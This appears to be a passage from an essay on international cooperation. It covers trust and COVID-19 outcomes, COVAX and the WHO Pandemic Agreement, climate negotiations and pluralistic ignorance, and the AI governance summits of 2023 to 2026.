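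Undercounting is a less serious objection than it seems. *Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness*, a later cross-country study, found that countries with more trust in health workers had more complete COVID-19 data, though trust in government didn't predict completeness. If trusting countries count more of their infections, raw figures should understate any benefit of trust. Bollyky and colleagues used estimates that correct for missing cases, and too large a correction in low-trust countries could create a false link between trust and fewer infections. But the link held in nearly all of their checks, which included using only places with blood-test surveys and leaving out the correction for uncounted deaths.

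Some countries fit the pattern badly. The Philippines had low adjusted rates of infection and death, though only about one Filipino in twenty told the World Values Survey that most people can be trusted. Sweden is nearly as trusting as Norway but chose much lighter restrictions, and in 2020 it recorded roughly ten times as many COVID-19 deaths per person. Few governments could hope to reach Denmark's level of trust within a decade. The study places Denmark at about the 75th percentile, but about three-quarters of Danes say that most people can be trusted, which is at or near the highest share in the world.

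Later work within the United States supports the finding. *Social trust and COVID-19 mortality in the United States* used survey answers from 2002 to 2018 and found lower COVID-19 mortality where people had been more trusting. The surveys came before the pandemic, so success against the virus can't have caused the trust they measured. In 2023, many of the *Lancet* researchers compared American states and also found fewer infections and deaths where people trusted each other more. Comparing places within one country removes many differences between national governments, though states still differ in income, politics and other ways.

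In an earlier study of 84 countries, by contrast, Frank Elgar and two colleagues reported in 2020 that recorded deaths in the first weeks were higher where people trusted each other more, and lower where they had more confidence in state institutions. The virus reached many rich, trusting European countries early, and those countries were good at recording deaths, so we probably can't infer much from this about the whole pandemic. Still, it shows how much such correlations depend on the period and the data.

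Trust within a population probably helps when a response depends on millions of people's daily behavior, as the refusal of polio vaccine in Pakistan also suggests. The exact percentages are much less certain. Trust at home did not make governments generous to other countries, since Denmark and other high-trust countries bought vaccine for their own people first.

### What crossed borders quickly

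Some international cooperation was very fast. On January 11, 2020, less than two weeks after the world learned of a cluster of pneumonia cases in Wuhan, the virologist Edward Holmes posted the virus's genome online on behalf of Zhang Yongzhen, a colleague in Shanghai. Within two days, the American company Moderna and US government scientists had settled on a vaccine design.

The Chinese government deserves little credit for the release of the genome. Its own laboratories had decoded it more than a week earlier, but officials had told laboratories not to publish. Zhang shared the genome without permission, and the authorities closed his laboratory the next day. He acted as a scientist, in a profession that rewards people for publishing first.

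Vaccine trials were also international. Pfizer and its German partner BioNTech enrolled about 44,000 people in six countries, while Oxford University and AstraZeneca ran trials in Britain, Brazil and South Africa. Companies needed volunteers in places where the virus was spreading, because a trial can show whether a vaccine works only after enough people in the comparison group fall ill.

Genomes and trial results are easy to share because one country can use them without leaving less for others, whereas each vaccine dose can be given to only one person. South Africans had volunteered for the AstraZeneca trial, but in early 2021 their government agreed to pay $5.25 a dose for the vaccine, more than twice the European Union's price.

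### How COVAX was meant to work

COVAX was a joint purchasing scheme that WHO set up in 2020 with Gavi, which buys vaccines for poorer countries, and CEPI, which funds vaccine development. It had three main parts:

- Richer countries would pay in advance for enough doses for 10 to 50 percent of their people, while donors would pay for 92 poorer economies.
- COVAX would use the money to order from many manufacturers, since nobody knew which vaccines would work.
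- Every member would receive doses in proportion to its population until each had enough for 20 percent, roughly its health workers and its most vulnerable people. After that, doses would go where the need was greatest.

COVAX aimed to ship two billion doses by the end of 2021 but didn't ship its billionth until mid-January 2022. More than half of the doses it shipped in 2021 went out in the last three months of the year. Many were surplus doses donated by rich countries, often close to expiring. By the end of 2021, most people in rich countries had received a vaccine, compared with about one in ten in the poorest. Oliver Watson and colleagues at Imperial College London later estimated that vaccines would have prevented 45 percent more deaths in low-income countries in their first year if every country had reached COVAX's 20 percent vaccination target.

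From the start, COVAX was behind other buyers in line for vaccines. By mid-November 2020, before any large trial had published full results, governments had reserved about 7.5 billion doses. Rich countries with 14 percent of the world's people had reserved just over half of those doses. COVAX did not prevent its richer members from also making their own deals.

Export restrictions then cut off much of what COVAX had ordered. COVAX's main early supplier was the Serum Institute of India, the world's largest vaccine maker. In March 2021, as infections surged in India, the government halted exports, and supplies to COVAX resumed only in late November. The United States kept nearly all of its early production at home. Italy used new EU rules to block 250,000 AstraZeneca doses bound for Australia.

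### Why governments bought first

COVAX offered rich countries a kind of insurance that they could buy for themselves. Suppose that each candidate vaccine has an independent 30 percent chance of working. A country with one contract has a 30 percent chance of getting a vaccine, while a country with six has

1 − 0.7⁶ ≈ 88 percent.

Contracts for ten vaccine candidates raise the chance that at least one succeeds to about 97 percent. A shared pool of ten therefore greatly helps a poor country that can afford only one contract, but it adds little for a rich country that already has six and would have to join the same queue as everyone else.

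Governments had less incentive to cooperate once the vaccines proved effective. Voters could punish a government that left some of its own elderly people unprotected by giving doses away in early 2021, but no one could punish it for a shortage in Malawi. Sending a dose to a nurse there might well have done more good globally, but most of the benefit would have gone to other countries. This is the structure of the prisoner's dilemma, and it explains why rich countries made large donations only after they had more vaccine than people willing to take it.

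Rich countries had selfish reasons to help. In January 2021 a study for the International Chamber of Commerce estimated that leaving poor countries unvaccinated could cost the world up to $9.2 trillion, with as much as half of the loss falling on rich economies. COVAX and the related programs for tests and treatments needed about $27 billion more. On those figures, rich countries would have saved money by paying the full amount themselves. But by then money couldn't buy doses that factories had already promised to other buyers. Governments could have reduced the conflict by paying for many more factories in mid-2020, as Michael Kremer and other economists urged. They built too few, which suggests, like the underfunding of the smallpox campaign, that states can fail to act even when it would clearly benefit them.

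The episode is strong evidence that shared understanding is not enough for cooperation. Governments knew the danger, knew that the others knew it, and mostly agreed that COVAX was a good idea, but they had no binding limit on early vaccine purchases and no penalty for failing to cooperate.

### What the Pandemic Agreement requires

In December 2021 WHO's members began work on a treaty to improve the response to the next pandemic. *Governing Pandemics Snapshot* (2025) describes a final day of talks that ran for more than 24 hours, with negotiators still stuck on one point, whether companies would have to transfer vaccine technology to poorer countries. Under the final text, transfer is "as mutually agreed", which a footnote defines as "willingly undertaken", so companies can refuse.

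According to IISD's *WHO Member States Adopt Pandemic Agreement*, a committee approved the text on May 19, 2025, by 124 votes to 0, and WHO's assembly adopted it by consensus the next day. Eleven countries abstained, including Russia, Iran, Israel, Italy and Poland. Third World Network, an advocacy group for developing countries, counted another 46 as absent and reported that some of the abstaining countries had not finished their domestic procedures or wanted to see the missing annex first. The United States had begun leaving WHO in January and sent no delegation, according to the American Public Health Association.

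Most of the duties in the text that WHO (2025) published leave parties wide discretion. Each party must plan for preventing and detecting outbreaks, "subject to the availability of resources". It must strengthen its health system "within the means and resources at its disposal". When it funds research on pandemic products, it must have a policy on including terms that promote fair access, but it chooses the terms. It assesses its own preparedness, and WHO helps only if asked. UN Geneva's *Nations adopt historic pledge guard against future pandemics* (2025) explains that WHO gets no power to change national laws or to order lockdowns, vaccinations or travel bans, despite false claims online.

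By the standard of Downs and colleagues, most of this is shallow, because a government could comply by doing roughly what it had already planned. The main exception is Article 12, which sets up a system for sharing pathogens and the products made from them. When WHO declares a pandemic emergency, manufacturers in the system would make 20 percent of their vaccines, treatments and tests available to WHO as they produce them. The BBC's *WHO agrees legally binding pandemic treaty* describes this as 10 percent donated and another 10 percent at affordable prices. Third World Network regards only the donation as guaranteed, because the rest depends on each manufacturer's nature and capacity. Munoz Tellez (2025), an analyst at the South Centre, which advises developing countries, notes that "manufacturer" here also covers universities, nonprofits and state-owned bodies.

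Governments left the details to an annex, and nobody can sign the agreement until WHO's assembly adopts the annex. The agreement then needs 60 ratifications to take effect, according to PAHO's *Member States approve WHO Pandemic Agreement in World Health Assembly Committee*. In early December 2026, it had no signatures or ratifications.

### Samples in exchange for vaccines

Vaccine makers need early samples of a new pathogen, or at least its genetic sequence, and many of the countries where new diseases appear have no vaccine industry. In 2007 Indonesia stopped sharing bird flu samples because companies could use them to make vaccines that Indonesians couldn't afford. WHO's members responded in 2011 with a scheme for pandemic influenza, in which manufacturers that receive samples sign contracts promising WHO some of their products. The annex would extend this idea to other diseases.

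Sharing information about a pathogen can also hurt the country that does it. When scientists in southern Africa reported the Omicron variant in November 2021, dozens of governments banned travelers from the region within days. A government that expects travel bans and no vaccine in return has a good reason not to report what it finds.

Two proposals for the new system are competing at the talks in Geneva. The table draws on Buder (2026), *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement*, and Cullinan (2026), *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks*.

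| | Africa Group's "federated" model | EU's "hybrid" model |
|---|---|---|
| Who holds samples and data | The countries or regions they came from | Existing laboratories and databases, under shared rules |
| How users get access | They agree to terms with the country or region and sign a benefit-sharing contract with WHO | Several routes with different conditions |
| Main priority | Control by the supplying countries and early obligations on users | Flexibility and wide participation |

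Both proposals include binding contracts, a network of laboratories that WHO coordinates, and a permanent identifier for tracing each sample's origin and who passed it on. They differ mainly on when a user's obligations begin. In December 2025 more than 80 countries submitted draft contracts that tied benefits to access from the outset. The EU and other industrialized countries replied that heavy obligations at the earliest stage would slow research and encourage companies to avoid the system.

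That last worry is realistic, because a company will sign only if going without the system would cost it more than signing. Suppose signing would cost it 10, mostly in donated and discounted doses. If it can get the sequence elsewhere two weeks late and the delay costs it 3, it won't sign. Supplying countries therefore have leverage only while samples and sequences are hard to get by other routes. Pakistan, speaking for its region in November, acknowledged the view that companies can get sequences anyway, but argued that this is no substitute for lawful and traceable access. "Countries will share rapidly and confidently when they can see what comes back," its delegate said. After COVAX, it is understandable that Pakistan asked for verification more than goodwill.

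The United States is also seeking pathogen samples through direct agreements with other countries. It has signed health agreements with around two dozen African countries since 2025 (Zimba, 2026, *Zambia to sign revised U.S. health deal*), and some of them include terms on sharing specimens and biological data (Patnaik, 2026, *A Closer Look*). If American companies can get samples this way, they have less reason to sign contracts with WHO. Some governments have resisted. Namibia refused such terms in talks about American support for its HIV program (Cullinan, 2026, *Namibia Rejects US Demands For Data And Pathogen-Sharing*), and Zambia's revised agreement drops them.

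The annex was due in May 2026, but WHO's assembly gave negotiators another year. In September they were still discussing which pathogens the system should cover and whether to exclude influenza, according to Ramakrishnan's *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (2026). The ninth round ended on November 13 without a deal, though the Brazilian co-chair, Tovar da Silva Nunes, reported considerable progress on both access and benefits (News.at's *WHO meldet Fortschritte bei Verhandlungen über Pandemie-Abkommen* (2026)). Further rounds will follow from January to March. The new deadline is May 2027, more than seven years after WHO declared COVID-19 an international emergency, and ratification can begin only after the annex is adopted.

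Even a finished annex might not prevent a repeat of 2021, because its contracts would bind manufacturers but not the governments that can block their exports. The Serum Institute had contracts to supply COVAX, but they were of little use once India stopped exports.

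## Climate change and the gap between concern and action

Governments had only months during the pandemic to decide who would get the first vaccines, but they have had decades to respond to climate change. In 1979 a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences, led by the meteorologist Jule Charney, estimated that doubling the carbon dioxide (CO₂) in the air would warm the world by about 3°C, which is still the best estimate. In 1988 governments set up the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), whose scientists review the evidence every few years. Government delegates approve each summary line by line and by consensus, so Saudi Arabia has formally accepted the same findings as island states that expect to lose land to the sea.

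Climate change has produced a more explicit shared understanding than almost any other danger, which makes it the hardest case for the view that shared understanding is enough to bring about action.

### From Rio to Paris

In Rio de Janeiro in 1992, governments signed a UN convention that committed them to prevent dangerous interference with the climate but set no binding limits on emissions. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 required industrial countries to cut their emissions to about 5 percent below 1990 levels between 2008 and 2012, but set no limits for developing countries, including China and India. The US Senate had already voted 95 to 0 against joining any treaty with such an exemption, and the United States never ratified the protocol.

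Canada did ratify, but its emissions rose anyway. In 2011 it withdrew, and its environment minister said that staying would have meant spending about C$14 billion on credits from other countries. The protocol penalized members for missing their targets but not for leaving, an example of Barrett's participation problem. All 36 countries that took part to the end complied, though nine did so only by buying credits. Much of the total cut came from Russia and Eastern Europe, where industry had collapsed before anyone signed. Downs and colleagues warned against admiring this kind of perfect compliance record.

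Leaders met in Copenhagen in 2009 but failed to agree on a successor to the Kyoto Protocol. A small group of them wrote a short accord with a 2°C goal and a promise of $100 billion a year for poorer countries by 2020, a sum that rich countries first reached in 2022.

The Paris Agreement of 2015 replaced negotiated national limits with pledges that each government writes for itself. Governments update their pledges every five years and report on their progress. A committee follows up but can't punish anyone. The United States left in 2020, rejoined in 2021 and left again in January 2026.

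| Year | What governments did | World CO₂ from fossil fuels |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 | Signed the convention | about 23 billion tonnes |
| 1997 | Adopted the Kyoto Protocol | about 24 billion |
| 2009 | Failed to replace it in Copenhagen | about 32 billion |
| 2015 | Adopted the Paris Agreement | about 35 billion |
| 2026 | Failed to agree on a final text in Antalya | 38.2 billion (projected) |

The last figure comes from CSIRO's *Global carbon budget* (2026), which projects a fall of 0.4 percent this year, partly because the conflict with Iran has disrupted oil supplies.

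The table can't show what emissions would have been without the treaties. Emissions of all greenhouse gases grew by 1.7 percent a year from 1990 to 2015 but have grown by only 0.8 percent a year since 2016, according to Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026), an account of the latest emissions gap report from the UN Environment Programme (UNEP). The slowdown roughly coincides with the Paris Agreement. But solar power was also becoming cheap and Chinese heavy industry was growing more slowly, so it is hard to say how much of the slowdown the agreement caused.

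Global emissions in 2025 were 58.4 billion tonnes of CO₂ equivalent, about the same as in 2024. UNEP now says that warming will certainly pass 1.5°C, the more ambitious of the two Paris goals. On the lowest path it still considers possible, warming would peak at 1.7 to 1.8°C and return to 1.5°C by 2100, but present pledges are far from that path.

| | Change from 2025 to 2030 | Change from 2025 to 2035 |
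|---|---|---|
| If countries keep their pledges in full | −5 to −8% | −11 to −15% |
| On the lowest path back to 1.5°C | −18% | −45% |

Even if countries keep their pledges, the world could warm by 2.6°C this century, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *World falling ‘dangerously short’ on climate action*. A year earlier, UNEP's *Emissions Gap Report 2025, Key Messages* (2025) put that figure at 2.3 to 2.5°C and estimated that the American withdrawal from the Paris Agreement would add about 0.1°C. Forecasts were around 3 to 3.5°C when governments adopted the agreement, so the outlook has improved since then, but it has not improved recently.

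### Antalya, November 2026

The latest annual climate conference, COP31, ended on November 22, two days late, after the European Union and others rejected the final text as too weak. It was the first since Copenhagen to end without a deal that everyone adopted, according to Hobson, Jackson and Erkoyun (2026) in *COP31 climate talks collapse as EU and others reject deal*. Delegates did agree on 36 narrower items, including some on finance and adaptation (Hürriyet Daily News' *COP31 reaches agreement on 36 issues despite final pact deadlock*).

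Governments at the climate summit disagreed over fossil fuels. Ireland's climate minister, speaking for the EU, refused to accept a declaration that didn't mention fossil fuels, according to The Brussels Times' *Marathon climate summit officially ends in stalemate* (2026). The same governments had all agreed in 2023 to call for a transition away from them.

Chatterjee and Kung (2026), in *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision*, gave the other side's account for Third World Network. They wrote that the EU threatened to walk out and that it claimed the support of 130 countries for a roadmap away from fossil fuels, while groups representing more than 100 developing countries opposed including it in the decision. Some negotiators suspected the hosts were consulting only rich countries. Others called the EU hypocritical because it was buying gas from Africa. Chatterjee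 and Kung's sympathies are plain, and much of their account comes from unnamed sources, but it gives a fair idea of how little the two sides trusted each other.

Such a quarrel is very damaging because the parties to the 1992 climate convention never adopted a voting rule, so they need consensus for nearly everything. The ozone treaty, by contrast, lets a two-thirds vote tighten its limits. In Antalya, the parties to the climate convention also failed to reach consensus on how to make decisions.

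### What people think other people want

Surveys find little of the public indifference that would explain all this. In 2021 and 2022, the economist Peter Andre and three colleagues had Gallup interview 129,902 people in 125 countries, which have 92 percent of the world's population. Asked whether they would give 1 percent of their household income every month to fight global warming, 69 percent said yes, and another 6 percent said they would give a smaller amount. Eighty-nine percent wanted their government to do more. People were less willing to pay in the richest fifth of countries (62 percent) than in the poorest fifth (78 percent).

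The interviewers also asked people to guess how many of 100 others in their country would give the 1 percent. The average guess was 43 overall, and in all 125 countries the average guess was lower than the true share.

Psychologists call this failure of common knowledge *pluralistic ignorance*. Most people want action, but most of them don't know they are in the majority. Someone who would contribute only if a majority did will refuse if she thinks the share is 43 percent, although she would agree if she knew it was 69. Her refusal then gives her neighbors another reason to think nobody cares. *Can homophily explain public underestimation of climate policy support?* (2026) cites evidence that 80 to 90 percent of Americans underestimate support for climate policies. Politicians may make the same mistake, which the paper suggests could lead them to do less.

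How much would it help to correct the error? In the survey, each extra percentage point that people guessed went with a 0.46-point higher chance of being willing to pay themselves. If the guess causes the willingness, then closing the gap of 26 points would add

26 × 0.46 ≈ 12 points,

and raise the willing share from 69 to about 81 percent. But the cause could easily run the other way, since people who care about the climate may simply assume that others are like them. To find out, researchers have to correct the guess and watch what happens.

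### Correcting the guess

The most encouraging result comes from *Misperceived Social Norms and Willingness to Act Against Climate Change* (Andre, Boneva and colleagues, 2024). The researchers asked Americans to divide $450 between themselves and a climate charity, and carried out a few of the choices, picked at random. Before choosing, some participants learned that 62 percent of Americans try to fight global warming, and others that 79 percent think people should try. The first message raised donations by $12, or 4.7 percent, and the second by $16, or 6.3 percent. Both messages also raised support for climate policies. The effects were largest among people who doubted that humans are changing the climate.

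Later studies have been much less encouraging. In *What We Think Others Think and Do About Climate Change*, Geiger, Köhler and colleagues (2025) surveyed 3,653 people in 11 countries and gave some of them the real figures for their own country. Believers in climate change who saw the figures became at most slightly more willing to voice their opinion, and other outcomes barely changed. According to the University of Exeter's *Learning about public consensus on climate change does little to boost people’s support for action*, participants in a 2026 study still remembered two weeks later how many others supported action, but their own policy preferences and plans had not changed. They initially thought climate policies were more feasible, but this effect faded. The University of Erfurt also reported experiments in which corrections failed to raise donations.

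Galdikiene, Jaraite and Kajackaite (2026), in *Pluralistic ignorance and climate policies*, found more mixed results. Telling people the true level of support for carbon taxes did not change donations by those who had underestimated it, and reduced donations by those who had overestimated it. But it made people willing to attend a climate discussion with their peers for a smaller reward.

Part of the gap may also come from a general tendency, noted by the Erfurt researchers, to underestimate large shares and overestimate small ones. That can't explain the whole gap, because a pull toward the middle could lower the average guess from 69 percent to 50 but not to 43.

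These experiments told people privately what others think, which is well short of common knowledge, and that limitation matters a good deal for the theory. A woman who learns that 79 percent of Americans agree with her has no reason to believe that the others have learned it too, so she may still expect them to hold back. In the laboratory games where communication worked, everyone saw everyone else's pledge on their screen. The one hopeful finding of Galdikiene and colleagues, about meeting others in public, fits this explanation, but it is only one result.

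The 69 percent figure may also overstate support, because saying yes to an interviewer doesn't commit anyone to paying. The answers are still some guide to behavior, since people in the United States who said yes gave 43 percent more to a climate charity than people who said no. Yet in 2018 voters in Washington State rejected a carbon fee by about 57 percent to 43, after oil companies spent heavily against it, and in 2021 Swiss voters narrowly rejected a stronger climate law. Pluralistic ignorance is a poor explanation for those defeats, because a fee binds everyone, so voters who were willing to pay if others did knew that others would have to pay too.

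### Free riding, and a club with tariffs

Olson's followers explain slow action more simply, arguing that most of the benefit of cutting emissions goes to other countries. When the United States government stopped counting the damage that American emissions do abroad, around 2017, its estimate of the harm from one tonne of CO₂ fell from about $50 to about $7. By these estimates, a cut that costs $20 a tonne is well worth making for the world as a whole, but the United States would spend more than it gained, much like paying 5 in the ten-country game to get back 1.

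Uncertainty makes cooperation even harder. Nobody knows exactly where the climate's dangerous thresholds lie, and the students in Barrett and Dannenberg's experiment stopped cooperating when they didn't know where the threshold in their game was.

William Nordhaus, who later won the Nobel prize in economics, proposed a remedy in *Climate Clubs* (2015). Members would set a domestic carbon price at or above an agreed minimum and put a uniform tariff on all imports from nonmembers. The tariff would penalize countries for staying out, as in the ozone treaty, and would not depend on how much carbon went into the goods. He modeled 15 regions, with carbon prices from $12.50 to $100 a tonne and tariffs of up to 10 percent. Without a tariff, only coalitions that did very little were stable. At $25 a tonne, a tariff of a few percent brought in most of the world, but at $100 the club had trouble attracting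 members even with the highest tariff.

A little algebra shows why the higher price is so much harder. Suppose a country cuts its emissions by 2 million tonnes for every dollar of the carbon price *p*. It makes the cheapest cuts first, so the average tonne costs it *p*/2. Its yearly cost, in millions of dollars, is

2*p* × *p*/2 = *p*².

If the country exports $100 billion a year to club members, a 3 percent tariff costs it at most $3,000 million. It will join if

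*p*² < 3,000, that is, when *p* is below about $55.

At $100 the cost is $10 billion, and the tariff would have to exceed 10 percent. Doubling the carbon price quadruples the cost of membership, while the penalty for staying out doesn't change. Downs and colleagues found the same problem with deep tariff cuts, where the temptation to cheat outgrew the punishment.

Nordhaus also assumed, optimistically, that outsiders would not retaliate. Nobody has built the club he proposed. A group of governments launched the Climate Club in 2023, but it has no tariffs.

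### The EU's border charge

The European Union has come closest, by acting alone. Since January 2026 it has applied a carbon charge to imported steel, aluminum, cement, fertilizer, hydrogen and electricity, and the charge will take full effect by 2034. Importers must buy certificates at the price European factories pay for their emissions, minus any carbon price already paid in the country of origin.

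That deduction gives foreign governments a reason to tax carbon themselves. If producing a tonne of steel causes 2 tonnes of CO₂ emissions and the European carbon price is €75 per tonne, the charge will be €150 once it applies in full. If the exporting country has no carbon price, the EU collects all of it. If that country charges €50 per tonne of CO₂, its own treasury collects €100 and the EU collects €50. The steel costs the same in Europe either way, so an exporting government that doesn't tax carbon gives up revenue it could have collected.

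Some governments have acted as this predicts. Turkey, which sends about two-fifths of its exports to the EU, passed a law in July 2025 that provides for a carbon market. China extended its own carbon market to steel, cement and aluminum that year. Both had other reasons to act, and China's carbon price is far below Europe's, so the evidence is suggestive at best. The charge also doesn't apply to goods a country makes for itself, so a steel company can send the output of its cleanest mill to Europe and sell the rest at home.

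The charge has also damaged trust. Developing countries regard it as a trade barrier that the EU imposed without asking them, and they complained about it again in Antalya. Still, it seems to have gained at least some cooperation from governments that resent it, although someone who thinks trust has to come first would say this wasn't worth the damage.

### Winners and losers at home

Michaël Aklin and Matto Mildenberger think the free-riding explanation is mostly wrong. In *Prisoners of the Wrong Dilemma* (2020), they argued that governments afraid of free riders would make their own emissions cuts depend on other countries' cuts, and would relax them when others cheated. But Europe and Japan ratified the Kyoto Protocol after the United States had rejected it, and no country followed when Donald Trump announced in 2017 that the United States would leave the Paris Agreement. On their account,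 climate policy depends on a fight within each country between those who would gain from it and those who would lose.

Suppose a policy costs each of 10,000 coal workers $50,000 and gives each of 100 million other citizens $10. The country gains $1 billion and loses $500 million, so it should adopt the policy. But Olson's logic also applies within a country: the coal workers will call their representatives, and hardly any of the other citizens will, because each has only $10 at stake.

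Australia fits this account well. It introduced a carbon price in July 2012 and repealed it in July 2014, after an election changed the government. Neither the science nor the behavior of other countries had changed in those two years. The United States passed a large package of clean-energy subsidies in 2022 and repealed much of it in 2025, also after an election.

Yet Aklin and Mildenberger's main test is weaker than it looks, as Amanda Kennard and Keith Schnakenberg pointed out in a 2023 reply. In a prisoner's dilemma, a selfish country contributes only as much as suits it, whether or not other countries cheat. So free riding also predicts that governments will ignore what others are doing.

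Small countries provide a better test. Britain produces less than 1 percent of the world's emissions and gets only a tiny part of the benefit from cutting them, so a free rider in its position would do almost nothing. It has roughly halved its emissions since 1990. Some of the cuts were cheap because gas was replacing coal anyway, but free riding alone can't explain why Britain also passed a law in 2008 that binds it to further cuts.

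The two explanations probably work together. Domestic conflict better explains why one country acts and another doesn't, and why policies come and go with elections. Free riding helps explain why supporters of climate policy are so often the weaker side, since most of the people who would gain from an Australian carbon price can't vote in Australia.

### How much is down to disagreement

Ignorance and denial have done some harm. American politicians have split sharply by party over climate science since the 1990s, and oil companies paid for campaigns to cast doubt on it. Climate laws are harder to pass when half the legislature disputes the problem.

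But differences in understanding don't match differences in emissions very well. Geiger and colleagues found that about 83 percent of people in the 11 countries they studied accepted that humans are at least partly responsible for climate change, and only about 3 percent thought it wasn't happening. In China, only about 2 percent thought it wasn't happening, yet China's emissions have grown more than any other country's. American emissions have fallen since 2005 despite the political fight over climate change, largely because gas became cheaper than coal.

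Governments also disagree about who should pay, even when they agree on the science. India can accept every sentence of an IPCC summary and still argue that countries that grew rich on coal should cut emissions first. Commitments are also harder to enforce than to check. Energy statistics make it fairly easy to estimate how much coal and oil a country burns, so other governments could see that Canada was missing its Kyoto target, but they had no way to make it comply.

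### Solar panels and batteries

The most useful change of the past twenty years, the fall in the price of clean energy technology, didn't come from a climate treaty. From 2000, Germany guaranteed high prices to anyone who fed solar power into the grid, and German electricity customers paid for it. Chinese manufacturers built huge factories to serve that market, with help from their government, which wanted a new export industry. The price of solar panels fell by about 90 percent in the 2010s. The price of battery packs for electric cars has fallen by a similar amount since 2010.

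In the ten-country game, a country pays 5 and gets back 1, so it keeps its money. If the price falls by more than 80 percent, the country pays less than 1 and will do so even if nobody else does. It no longer needs to trust the others, check on them, or care about the climate. Pakistan, for example, has imported enormous numbers of Chinese solar panels since 2023, mainly because its grid electricity is expensive and unreliable.

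Concern about climate change did play a part at the start. German voters who worried about the environment supported solar subsidies that made little sense as a way to protect Germany alone, and everyone else got cheaper panels. This supports the view that understanding *helps*, but one country's voters were enough to start the fall in prices without waiting for the rest of the world to agree.

Solar and wind have grown faster since the Paris Agreement than even the most optimistic forecasts predicted, according to Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026), a blog post that reproduces parts of UNEP's summary. CSIRO counts 40 economies that grew over the past decade while significantly reducing their fossil CO₂ emissions, up from 22 in the decade before.

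So far, cheaper clean technology has slowed the growth of emissions more than it has reduced them. Over the past decade, 63 countries cut their emissions by a total of 1.8 billion tonnes, while 124 increased theirs by 7.2 billion. CSIRO projects that solar, wind and electric vehicles will offset about two-thirds of the growth in emissions from rising demand in 2026. Cheap solar panels do little to reduce emissions from cement, aviation or cattle. In those sectors the cleaner choice often still costs more, and a country that makes it pays for a benefit that mostly goes to others. UNEP says it is too soon to conclude that global emissions have peaked, 47 years after the Charney committee's warning and 29 years after the first binding limits.

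## Talks on advanced AI, 2023 to 2026

Talks on advanced AI began before experts agreed on its dangers, whereas climate scientists broadly agreed on what was warming the planet by the time governments first limited greenhouse gases. In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic joined hundreds of researchers in a one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, thought such fears were ridiculous. Governments therefore had to work out what the danger was while deciding what to do about it.

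### Four summits

Britain hosted the first AI summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The United States, China, 26 other countries and the EU signed a declaration that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", deliberately or by accident. The declaration gave them a little common knowledge as well as shared understanding, because each government saw the others acknowledge the risk.

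| Summit | Who signed the main text | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul, May 2024 | 27 countries and the EU | Yes | No |
| Paris, February 2025 | About 60 countries | No | Yes |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | More than 80 countries | Yes | Yes |

Britain called its meeting the AI Safety Summit, France held an AI Action Summit and India an AI Impact Summit. As more countries signed, the declarations dealt less with catastrophe and more with growth and access. The United States and Britain both refused to sign in Paris. The American vice president, JD Vance, warned there that too much regulation could kill the industry, while Britain refused partly because it thought the text avoided the harder questions about national security. The United States did sign the New Delhi declaration, which placed no obligations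 on it, even though Michael Kratsios, Donald Trump's science adviser, told the meeting that his government totally rejected global governance of AI.

At the summits, companies promised more than governments did. In Seoul, 16 companies, including the Chinese firm Zhipu AI, promised to publish safety policies and not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below limits they would set themselves. However, a company that breaks these promises faces only bad publicity.

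### Two scientific panels

The Bletchley summit also commissioned the International AI Safety Report, which the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio leads. The first full edition came out in January 2025 and the second in February 2026, with contributions from about a hundred experts. About thirty countries, including China, nominated advisers. The United States declined to back the second edition.

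The report reviews evidence on what AI systems can do, what harm they might cause and how well safeguards work, but makes no policy recommendations. It describes an "evidence dilemma" in which governments that act early may choose measures that turn out to be useless, but if they wait for firm evidence, the harm may happen first. The students in Magdeburg faced a similar problem when they didn't know how many chips would avert disaster, but with AI, experts also disagree about whether there is a disaster to avert.

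The AI report's writers have the final say on its content, whereas governments approve every line of an IPCC summary. This makes the AI report quicker to produce and probably franker. It also means no government has formally accepted the findings, so a delegate can ignore them without contradicting anything their government has agreed to.

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance and a second scientific body, a panel of 40 experts. The assembly appointed the experts in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay voting against.

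| Body | What it can do | What it can't do |
|---|---|---|
| AI summits | Set an agenda, commission reports, get companies to make public promises | Bind anyone or check what they do |
| International AI Safety Report | Give officials a common summary of the evidence | Recommend policies or commit governments to its findings |
| UN scientific panel | Publish an annual report that any UN member can use | Prescribe policies or study military uses |
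| UN Global Dialogue | Let every UN member take part, including those without AI companies | Adopt binding rules |

The UN resolution scheduled the first dialogue for Geneva in July 2026, with the panel's first report as its scientific starting point, and the second for New York in 2027. Each dialogue produces a summary by its co-chairs rather than a text negotiated by governments. This avoids the kind of deadlock that stopped the climate conference in Antalya, but it leaves nothing for anyone to comply with.

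A smaller group of scientists comes closer to what Haas described. Since 2023, Chinese and Western researchers, including Bengio and the Chinese computer scientist Andrew Yao, have met privately in the International Dialogues on AI Safety. In Beijing in March 2024, they agreed on several red lines that no AI system should cross, such as copying or improving itself without human approval. Like the Pugwash scientists, they share some causal beliefs and have access to officials on both sides. But they represent only one camp in a divided field, whereas the ozone chemists largely agreed with one another by 1988.

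In March 2026 the London research institute Chatham House argued that the interests of the main players in AI are misaligned and that better summits won't fix this. The table of signatures supports the argument. China and the United States both signed a much more alarming text at Bletchley than the one in Paris, which China signed and the United States didn't. The scientific evidence of danger had not weakened in between, but the American government had changed, and the new one saw rules as a competitive disadvantage.

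Summits may still be useful. A meeting can't create a common interest, but governments may have common interests that they haven't acted on because nobody has arranged it. The United States and China looked for such interests in their 2026 talks.

### From Geneva to Beijing

The United States and China held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in Lima that people, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither country wanted to hand that decision to a machine anyway. Biden left office two months later, and the official AI talks stopped.

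Trump and Xi met in Beijing from May 13 to 15, 2026. AI came up only lightly, according to CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition*, and neither government's account explicitly mentioned competition over technology. The two sides discussed an official dialogue on AI but did not set one up.

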